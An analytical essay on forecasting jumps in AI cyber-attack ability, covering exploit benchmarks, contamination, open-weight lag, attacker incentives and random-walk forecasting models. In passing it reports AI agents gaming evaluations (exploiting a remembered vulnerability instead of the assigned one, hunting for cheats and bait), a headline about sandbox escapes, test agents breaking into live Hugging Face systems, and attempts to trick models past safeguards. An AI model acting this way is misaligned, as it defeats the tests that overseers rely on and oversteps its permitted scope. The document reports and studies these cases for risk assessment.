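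Memorisation could be a serious problem on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, up from 78.5% for the previous model according to Alex Goryachev. OpenAI was worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 vulnerabilities made public more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on that version. The newer vulnerabilities may have been harder, but a forecaster who used the original score would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model could exploit new vulnerabilities. The improvement was still real, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version.

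GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security work, came out in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same software. But GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised model and GPT-5.6 Sol is a general one. The previous specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. If the real ceiling is about 65%, GPT-6 Cyber solved about three quarters of what was possible, and ExploitGym will soon be too easy to measure the next jump.

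Anthropic's newest models also improved, although the evidence on hacking is less detailed. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better at finding vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to the public with stronger safeguards. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index in November, above the level projected from the trend before GPT-6 Astra.

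That score also suggests that general progress has sped up. Point Estimate's approximate scores for Mythos Preview were between 160 and 162, so the best score rose by about 13 points in seven months, or about 22 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier figure was 14 points a year. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI did not calculate the April score itself.

If Mythos Preview's advance had depended on one company's secret, open-weight models should have fallen further behind than usual. But Lambert (2026) judges in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level by about September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer delay on the Cyber-ECI, which might put GLM-5.3 just short of that level. Either way, the gap was close to the four to seven months that AISI had found for earlier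 models. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, so the ability was not limited to benchmarks.

By December 2026, the evidence favoured a faster pace over a single jump. It doesn't show whether progress was steady at the faster pace or came in two jumps with little progress over the summer between them. GPT-6 Astra came three months after Mythos 5, but its CyScenarioBench score was ahead by about six months of progress at the old rate, so it could count as a second jump of about three months.

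AI Impacts' rule of switching to a faster trend after two surprising records in a row would have helped, although it doesn't specify exactly when to switch. A forecaster who counted Mythos 5 as the second surprise would have switched in June, when later models still seemed to be levelling off. One who required another large advance before switching would have waited until September and spent the summer preparing for models weaker than the one OpenAI was about to release.

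## What cyber benchmarks leave out

A forecaster who had predicted GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores exactly still could not have said how many more attacks to expect without also assuming that the scores reflect skill, that the tests resemble real targets, that attackers can get the model, and that they would achieve more with it than they already do without it. A jump in scores matters to defenders only to the extent that these assumptions hold.

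### Leaked solutions, shortcuts and faulty tasks

Most exploit benchmarks use old vulnerabilities, so a model may have read the solutions during training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on ExploitBench, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability in its task, then recalled a different old one and exploited that instead. It also got a perfect score at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, which is easier to explain if it already knew some of the answers.

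GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% on ExploitBench to 39% on OpenAI's version with newer vulnerabilities. Differences in scoring probably explain a good part of the fall, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the model had memorised. ExploitBench gives partial credit, and it gives full credit if any one of five attempts succeeds. The newer version counts only full exploits, and its score seems to be an average over attempts, since a simple count out of 20 vulnerabilities would be a multiple of 5%. If every attempt had an independent 39% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time. The real figure would be lower because models tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. OpenAI adds that some of the newer vulnerabilities may not allow a full exploit.

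The same test shows how a technical limit can exaggerate a jump. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% in OpenAI's main comparison, but according to a footnote, the benchmark stopped it after 300 turns, and the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. On the example curve for time horizons, using the higher score shrinks GPT-6 Astra's lead from about 3.5 doublings to 2.3. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the limit had added more than five months of apparent progress.

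Some tests also have faulty grading. In SEC-bench Pro, models must find vulnerabilities in browser software, but OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grading program did not reliably detect whether a model had found the intended vulnerability. Some tasks are impossible because a benchmark's creators can't always tell whether a vulnerability is exploitable.

Impossible tasks encourage cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in one OpenAI test, most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had an impossible task. Models differ in how readily they cheat. When OpenAI set up bait outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol went after it in about half the tests and GPT-6 Astra never did. If testers count cheating as failure, a model that stops wasting attempts on it can score higher without being any better at hacking.

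### Testing on unpublished vulnerabilities

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use vulnerabilities with no published solutions. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on five pieces of software. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some that they had reported privately but that were still unfixed. The fifth was a variant of a communication protocol that they built for the study.

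Each system had up to three hours to write either an exploit or a repair. In some runs it also received a hint about where in the code to look. Grading programs written by the researchers gave each result a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and a repair had to leave the software working. Seven systems had enough results for a comparison:

| Model | Average attack score | Average repair score |
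|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI model with special access for security work | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

This ranking is very different from the one on public benchmarks. Kimi K3's attack score was almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but on ExploitBench Kimi K3 scored 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. Contamination could explain the reversal if GPT-5.6 Sol was trained on more of the published solutions. But the two models also ran in different software, and with only five targets, one or two unusual tasks could reorder the whole table. OpenAI's safeguards are a less likely explanation, since the model with special access for security work did no better.

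The researchers also ran three systems on 209 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, where between 77% and 96% of attacks succeeded. The difference between these results and the ones in the table isn't necessarily due to leaked solutions, because an attack on a disclosed vulnerability only had to reproduce visible signs of the flaw, and the models received diagnostic information about the crash. Heldt and colleagues say that the comparison can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of difficulty, scoring and the choice of systems. A cleaner test would compare one model's results on equally hard vulnerabilities from just before and just after its training data ends.

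A smaller experiment tested GPT-6 Sol, a relative of GPT-6 Astra, on the same five pieces of software. Its 17 attacks averaged 0.12, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. This shows no sign of the jump seen on other tests in September, but with so few attacks, even a doubling could have gone unnoticed.

### Short tasks and whole attacks

A model can have hacking skill and still be unable to carry out an attack. RAND, a research organisation, has shown that short tasks quickly became easy. In an earlier study, it gave people capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and chatbots from August 2025 to help them. Both novices and technically trained participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

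In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's software that lets a model run commands itself. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge.

This is a large change over about eight months in what a novice can do, but it doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the newer models also acted for themselves instead of advising a person. A 2025 model running its own commands might have done much better than the people it advised.

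In one case, a model used progress another model had already made on the target. A real attacker could also benefit from an earlier break-in. But in a benchmark, this gives the later model credit for the earlier one's work, so testers have to reset the target before every run.

Whole attacks remained much harder than short tasks in early 2026. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on short tasks but completed none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. It often identified a plausible way in, then lost the thread over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and the company's later report on GPT-6 Astra show how much changed by September:

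| Model | Network attack tasks | Vulnerability and exploit tasks | Evasion tasks | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | 86% | 72% | 53% | none completed |
| GPT-5.5, April | 100% | 92% | 54% | some completed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% on average |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% on average |

Small differences in the table mean little. When Irregular retested GPT-5.6 Sol for its September report, the scores on the three kinds of short task were four to six points lower.

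A flat score can hide a big change in ability. Scores on network attack tasks reached their ceiling in April and stayed there, but between April and September models went from completing some long scenarios to succeeding in more than half of their attempts at them. A forecaster who relied on the strong short-task scores of early 2026 would also have been misled into thinking that models could already carry out whole attacks.

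### Targets without defenders

Even completing a scenario may be weak evidence that a model could attack a well-defended network. AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. CAISI points out that The Last Ones also has a deliberately built route to the target, which a real network may not have. When Kimi K3 completed this range, CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

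A simple calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose a model always completes a 32-step attack on an undefended range. On a defended network, each step has a 5% chance of alerting a team that then stops the attack. The model's chance of success is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%.$$

If a model's successor halves the chance of an alert from 5% to 2.5% per step, its success rate on defended networks rises to 44%. That would be more than double the earlier model's rate, but both models would score 100% on the undefended range.

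Irregular's evasion tasks come closest to measuring this, and the scores barely changed in 2026. That is mildly reassuring, although the tasks are short and test models against existing monitoring tools rather than people looking for an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and accept that these will be expensive and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

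A model can also succeed against real software without producing a usable attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the faulty code may not run in a particular system's setup, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra exploited a new vulnerability in a common browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that normally contains such an attack. A criminal would also have had to get past the sandbox.

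The same company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The targets may have differed, but automated tests may also understate what a model can do when skilled people run it. Range results are still worth taking seriously even though the ranges lack defenders. METR describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

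Tests of attack skill also leave out what the same models can do for defenders. In the study by Heldt and colleagues, repair scores were higher than attack scores on two of the five unpublished targets and lower on three. On the 209 disclosed vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. These results suggest that a jump in attack skill may bring little improvement in repair.

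Even after a defending model had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 testing periods. Some of the repairs tested were unfinished, so the failure rate for final repairs could be lower.

### When attackers get the ability

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail by finding the earlier closed models with the most similar results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

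The lag between closed and open-weight models varies a good deal by task. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could complete a CyScenarioBench scenario at the end of 2025. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and a few months later Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model Irregular had seen do it. On challenges using real systems, Kimi K3 solved none, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same month, solved 19 of 197. GLM-5.3 matched Claude Opus 5 on Heldt and colleagues' unpublished vulnerabilities. The lag for the skill a defender is worried about could therefore be very different from the average of four to seven months.

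A jump at the frontier should therefore reach most attackers some months later, and it may reach them more gradually. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it privately takes expensive hardware, and criminal groups will take different amounts of time to learn to use it. But anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it is released. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's level after roughly the usual delay, whereas a seven-month jump by closed models should have made the delay about seven months longer if open models had continued at their old pace. The evidence for a delay is stronger than the evidence that the jump reaches attackers more gradually.

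An ability is often cheaper to use by the time it reaches open models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may have differed. An attack that was too expensive to repeat thousands of times with a closed model may become affordable with an open one a few months later.

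Some attackers won't wait for an open model if they can get round the safeguards on a closed one. OpenAI tested this with requests designed to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests have to pass OpenAI's other filters, and attackers who keep trying may lose their account. Testers usually measure benchmark scores with safeguards off, so better safeguards can reduce the harm from a jump in ability without changing the score.

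### Whether attackers need it

Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* argues that a new technology doesn't by itself cause more attacks. Attackers want money, secrets or disruption, and they choose the easiest way to get them. Most already succeed with fake emails, stolen passwords and vulnerabilities their victims never fixed. Finding new vulnerabilities isn't what holds them back, so a model that is much better at it shouldn't produce a sudden wave of attacks.

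As evidence, Saxe cites similar predictions about other kinds of AI that did not come true. Attackers have had easy access to cheap chatbots, convincing artificial voices and faked videos for some time and do use them, but Saxe sees far less of a surge than many people expected. New exploits should spread even more slowly, because using one against a real target takes more skill and equipment than sending fraudulent messages.

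A reader replied that the surge did happen. Reported losses from US internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, about 38% a year. These figures don't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. The reader also describes the growth as fairly consistent since 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so AI probably wasn't the main cause.

A stronger reason to doubt Saxe is that attackers have become much faster at exploiting new vulnerabilities. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities and their exploits. In 2018, attackers took a median of 771 days to exploit a vulnerability after it became public. The median was down to 68 days by 2021 and 5.3 days by 2023, and in 2025 it reached zero. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools and so has an interest in the conclusion.

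The trend is probably less steep than it looks. If the analysis sorts vulnerabilities by the year they became public, it can't yet include one from 2025 that attackers first exploit in 2027, and leaving out such slow cases lowers the recent medians. Also, AI models could do very little hacking before 2024, and most of the fall came before then. So attackers do value new vulnerabilities, but they learned to exploit them quickly without much help from AI.

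AI could still speed up the slower cases. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a working exploit five hours after developers added a fix to a program's public code. The fix reached users in the next release, four days later. Even a company that installed every update on the day it came out would have been exposed for most of that time.

Anthropic's records of misuse show what some attackers ask AI to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used its models to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used them to move between computers inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample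 includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

The low figure for work inside networks fits Saxe's argument if attackers could do that work well enough themselves. It would also fit if the models weren't yet good at it. The study ends in March 2026, just after models began completing long attack scenarios in Irregular's tests. If lack of ability was the obstacle, this kind of misuse should have grown quickly since then, and a count for the following year would help show whether it did.

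### Errors in both directions

The effect of a jump in AI exploit development depends on how much of an attacker's work it replaces. Suppose a criminal group spends 10% of its effort on exploits and the rest on choosing victims, getting into their accounts and collecting money. If AI did all the exploit work, the group could carry out only about 11% more attacks with the same effort. An espionage group that spends 80% of its effort on exploits could carry out five times as many attacks as before. The same benchmark jump could therefore be barely noticeable to a small business but very serious for a defence ministry.

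The threat from AI-assisted attacks can also rise suddenly without a jump in benchmark scores. Guru and colleagues gave the highest possible risk score to an espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The group used 30 hacking techniques, but dozens of attackers rated as medium risk used at least as many. It scored higher because it had built software that let Claude link those techniques together and carry out much of the operation by itself. Testing each technique separately would have shown nothing new. A cheaper open-weight model could similarly increase the threat without setting a record on any test, by giving far more people an ability that is already six months old.

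## How past forecasts did, and how to allow for jumps

Most people who made dated forecasts of AI hacking ability set them too low, mainly because they underestimated the pace of progress. The best record of such forecasts is for Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four professional competitions. The fastest human teams took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. By the end of 2025, the best AI score was 82%.

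### Two forecasts of Cybench

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted Cybench scores in two steps. It first extended the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. It then used the scores of 17 models to work out the Cybench score that usually goes with a given rating. The predicted scores for January 2026 were 55% with simple software around the model and 66% with the best software available.

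The result was 16 percentage points above the higher forecast. When Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on older models and general benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 points, but some of those tests covered forecasts only two months ahead. A miss of 16 points isn't extraordinary for a forecast eleven months ahead. The result came about half a year earlier than the same forecast implied. Its curve had the best score reaching 82% in about July 2026 and 90% in about December.

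The other forecast comes from a survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, which Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. It had 421 respondents. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were hardly sceptics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
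|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, expert = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | no forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | no forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

Both forecasts were too high for fixing software, so the forecasters weren't underestimating AI across the board. Cybench was the survey's largest miss.

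Part of that miss came from an out-of-date starting point. The survey gave respondents 35% as the best Cybench score, but a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. A rise from 35% to the median forecast of 62% triples the odds of success. The same tripling from 45% would have given a median of 71% and removed almost half of the error.

Epoch AI also read explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend. Many wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cyber risk to "medium" by the end of 2025. The median answer was 60%, and OpenAI raised the rating within about three months of the survey's close.

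### Jumps, slopes and full tests

An ordinary trend with the right slope would have predicted the Cybench result quite well. On the example curve for time horizons, going from 45% to 82% in a year takes about 2.5 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. The survey's expected rise from 35% to 62% works out at one doubling every 7.5 months. These figures are close to AISI's two estimates for the cyber time horizon, 4.7 months and eight months, though the match is partly luck because it depends on the steepness of the example curve. The result can be explained without a jump in 2025, although two end points can't rule one out.

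Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their slope might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that predated the new emphasis on reasoning, and their forecasts did not allow for models using more compute per task. They also noted that few people had tried to maximize models' scores on Cybench. Their Cybench forecasts with simple software and with the best software differed by only 11 points, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, so better software could probably still raise scores a lot.

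The test could still measure further improvement, since a score of 82% left about seven tasks unsolved. AISI's tests could not fully measure the time horizons of the spring 2026 models, so nobody can say exactly how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded forecasts based on AISI's doubling times.

Forecasts on two small question sites came closer on Cybench. Nine forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* together estimated 82.6%. Traders on Manifold's question of the same name gave a 20% chance to the range that proved right and 42% to higher scores. Both sites let people update their forecasts as news comes in, so these forecasts may reflect attention to recent results more than foresight.

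Some forecasts can't be scored against the published result. The forecast in AI 2027's *Security Forecast* allowed a model up to ten submissions per task and covered the best model inside any company, whether or not the public knew about it. A public score from single attempts can't show whether that forecast was right.

### Experts and the slope

Experts' forecasts show the same error, though most concern programming rather than hacking. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for the length of the longest software task that the best model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding results in forecasting contests.

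Those answers imply a doubling time of about seven months. In METR's data, the doubling time had been about 4.2 months since late 2024, and extending that trend would have given six hours. The experts had therefore assumed growth that was too slow, even leaving aside the possibility of a jump. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so almost all the progress the experts had expected by December had already happened.

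Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed. In mid-January, a METR researcher made forecasts for 2026. A month later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecasts about software already felt "much too conservative".

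Respondents to the survey that covered Cybench also underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. None of these forecasts is about hacking, so they can't show how much of the error in hacking forecasts came from jumps. But when forecasts are too low on many different questions, underestimating the steady rate of growth is a simpler explanation than a separate jump in each.

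### A random walk with drift

A forecaster can't fix this just by raising every estimate, because the next miss could be in the other direction. It is better to give a range and to base its width on past errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to do this for the cost of technologies. In their model, the logarithm of the cost, $y$, changes at each step by

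$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1},$$

where $\mu$ is the drift, or average change, and $n$ is a random shock with a typical size of $K$. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

A random walk and AISI's fitted curve give different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose an AI model is seven months ahead of trend. The fitted curve stays where it was, so it predicts very little progress for the next seven months. In a random walk the surprise is permanent, so it predicts normal progress from the new level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

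They tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many chemicals. For each past year, they pretended not to know what came next, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

The model says that the typical error of a forecast $\tau$ steps ahead, based on $m$ past changes, is roughly

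$$s = K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

The first term under the root comes from new shocks, which partly cancel out. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which accumulates because it repeats at every step. With five past changes, the two terms are equal five steps ahead, and beyond that the drift term is larger.

### When a new point is surprising

This formula supplies the typical error needed to judge whether a new model is a real surprise. Suppose the best cyber time horizon grew by 0.3, 1.0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 doublings in five successive quarters. The average is 0.64 doublings a quarter, which matches a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the usual estimate of $K$ is 0.30. One quarter later, a new model appears seven months, or 1.5 doublings, above the forecast. The typical error for that distance is

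$$s = 0.30\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.32,$$

so the model is about 4.6 typical errors above the forecast.

If errors followed the normal bell curve, the chance of a result that high would be about 1 in 400,000. But five changes are too few for a reliable estimate of $K$, and the growth may have looked steady by luck. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution, which allows for this. With it, the chance is about 1 in 200, which is still surprising.

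The odds also depend on the age of the forecast. If the forecast had been made a year earlier, the typical error would be 0.8 doublings, and the same lead would have a chance of about 1 in 15. An analyst can therefore make the same model look like a break from the historical trend or like fairly ordinary luck by choosing when the forecast starts.

Even that range is too narrow for real technologies. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the simple model predicts, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Their correction for this raises the chance to about 1 in 9.

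They also found that technologies with faster progress are less predictable. The cyber time horizon grows about twice as fast as anything in their data, so the pattern may not apply to it. If it does, their two fitted curves suggest yearly shocks of 1.1 or 2.0 doublings, and a lead of 1.5 doublings over a year would be unremarkable. Time horizons may be less noisy than costs, but AISI's record is too short to tell.

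Checking one extrapolation against another is less reliable than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. METR's software trend and AISI's cyber trend could likewise agree closely and both be wrong.

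### Adding jumps to the trend

Farmer and Lafond's model has no jumps, only ordinary shocks. A forecaster who wants to allow for jumps can add them as a separate term:

$$\log_2 h(t) = \log_2 h_0 + \frac{t}{d} + \text{noise} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i.$$

Here $h_0$ is today's time horizon, $d$ is the doubling time, $N$ is the number of jumps by time $t$, and $J_i$ is the size of each jump in doublings. Jumps arrive randomly, averaging $\lambda$ a year. The forecaster has to supply the doubling time, the amount of noise, and the rate and size of the jumps.

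Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour. In twelve months, a doubling time of eight months multiplies it by $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. On the faster trend, a jump of seven months, about the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview, multiplies it by a further $2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8$. The horizon after a year would then be:

| Doubling time | No jump | One 2.8-fold jump |
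|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 16.5 hours |

Being wrong about the slope changes the forecast by a factor of 2.1, and the jump changes it by a factor of 2.8. The two matter about equally, but the slope affects every forecast, whereas the jump may not happen. A forecaster who expected the slow trend without a jump, and then saw a horizon of 8 hours, would also struggle to tell whether a jump or a faster trend caused most of the error.

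To turn these cases into a forecast, suppose that the two doubling times are equally likely, that the noise over a year has a typical size of 0.6 doublings, and that there is at most one jump. The results for the horizon after twelve months are:

| Assumptions | Median | Exceeded 1 time in 10 | Exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trend, no jumps | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Fast trend, no jumps | 5.9 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
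| Either trend, no jumps | 4.1 hours | 8.4 hours | 10 hours |
| Either trend, 8% chance of a jump | 4.3 hours | 9.8 hours | 13 hours |
| Either trend, 26% chance of a jump | 5.1 hours | 14 hours | 19 hours |

Moving from the slow trend to the fast one doubles every number in the row. Raising the chance of a jump from zero to 26% increases the median horizon by only a quarter but nearly doubles the 95th percentile. Planners can therefore almost ignore jumps if they need only the most likely outcome, but not if they have to withstand the bad cases.

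The slope matters more over longer periods. After two years, the slow trend gives 8 hours and the fast one 34, more than four times as long, while a single jump still adds only a factor of 2.8. Ho and colleagues had this problem when they extended their general index by three years. They were fairly sure of the slope, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, but their forecast, converted into time horizons, still ranged from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

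The slope may be more uncertain than the two values in the example suggest. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a market about software tasks, traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time below three months, which means at least 16-fold growth in a year. They gave a 5% chance to one above seven months, which means at most about 3.3-fold growth.

### How little history fixes the jumps

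This model uses history only to estimate the rate and size of jumps, and both estimates are very uncertain. The 8% and 26% in the example come from AI Impacts' rates per data point, assuming six record-setting models a year. The same records give 0.1% if we count by year instead. All these rates are probably too high.

The size of a jump is also hard to estimate. The median size of AI Impacts' ten large jumps was 2.4 doublings. Using that instead of 1.5 in the last row of the table raises the one-in-twenty level from 19 hours to about 36 hours.

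Farmer and Lafond give a reason to doubt that the extra term is needed. If rare, large jumps were an important part of progress, extreme forecast errors should be more common than ordinary shocks can explain, and they found little evidence of this. Their data includes some clear changes of trend, but these weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. But they had only about a thousand yearly figures, so a handful of jumps could easily go unnoticed. They also studied costs, mostly of chemicals, which may behave differently from a new attack ability, and they dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement.

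The record of AI hacking can't show how often jumps happen either. If Mythos Preview counts as the only jump in two years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one jump every 80 years to almost three a year. A forecaster therefore has to choose a rate partly by judgement, and should show how the forecast changes with other rates.

### A jump or a new slope

The model separates one-off jumps from changes in the growth rate, but a few data points can't show which occurred. Suppose the best horizon doubles 2.8 times in six months, when a doubling time of 4.7 months predicted 1.3 doublings. A one-off jump of 1.5 doublings would explain the difference, and so would a new doubling time of 2.2 months. Over the next six months, the horizon would grow 2.4-fold if there had been a jump, but almost sevenfold if the doubling time had changed.

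Results from later models would soon distinguish such extreme cases, but a moderate change of pace takes much longer to recognise. With the noise assumed above, it would take more than fifteen months to clearly distinguish a doubling time of 4.7 months from one of eight months, and almost two years to distinguish it from one of 3.5 months. A defender who waited for the answer would lose the time that the forecast was supposed to provide.

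Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that tests of current models can't predict discontinuous progress. A dangerous ability could appear in the same model as the weaker version that developers often hope will come first and give them time to react. It could also arrive between two tests if evaluators plan to retest only after a certain amount of progress.

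The starting point of a forecast may be wrong too. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common kind of vulnerability. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in single attempts and all of them with repeated attempts. On the example curve, the rise from 5% to 71% equals about 5.5 doublings, or more than two years of progress at AISI's pace. A forecast that started from the lower score would be far too low, even if the forecaster had estimated the slope and the jumps well.

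These objections are right that the model can't predict when a jump will come, and that a forecaster shouldn't treat the jump rate as knowledge of the future. But a defender mainly needs to know how bad things could plausibly get before the defences are ready, and for that purpose it often doesn't matter whether the cause is a jump or a steeper trend.

Suppose a company needs a year to rebuild its network and would be in serious danger once models could reliably complete ten-hour attacks. Today's horizon is one hour. Under the table's assumptions, the chance of passing ten hours within the year is 5% without jumps, 9% with an 8% chance of a jump, and 19% with a 26% chance. If rebuilding would prevent a successful attack, and such an attack would cost more than twenty times as much as rebuilding, the company should start now on any of the three estimates.

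If the attack would cost only ten times as much as the precaution, the decision depends on the jump rate, which we can't estimate precisely enough from history. The argument from the upper tail therefore works best for precautions that are cheap compared with the damage, such as faster updates and tested backups. It is less useful for deciding whether to replace an entire system.

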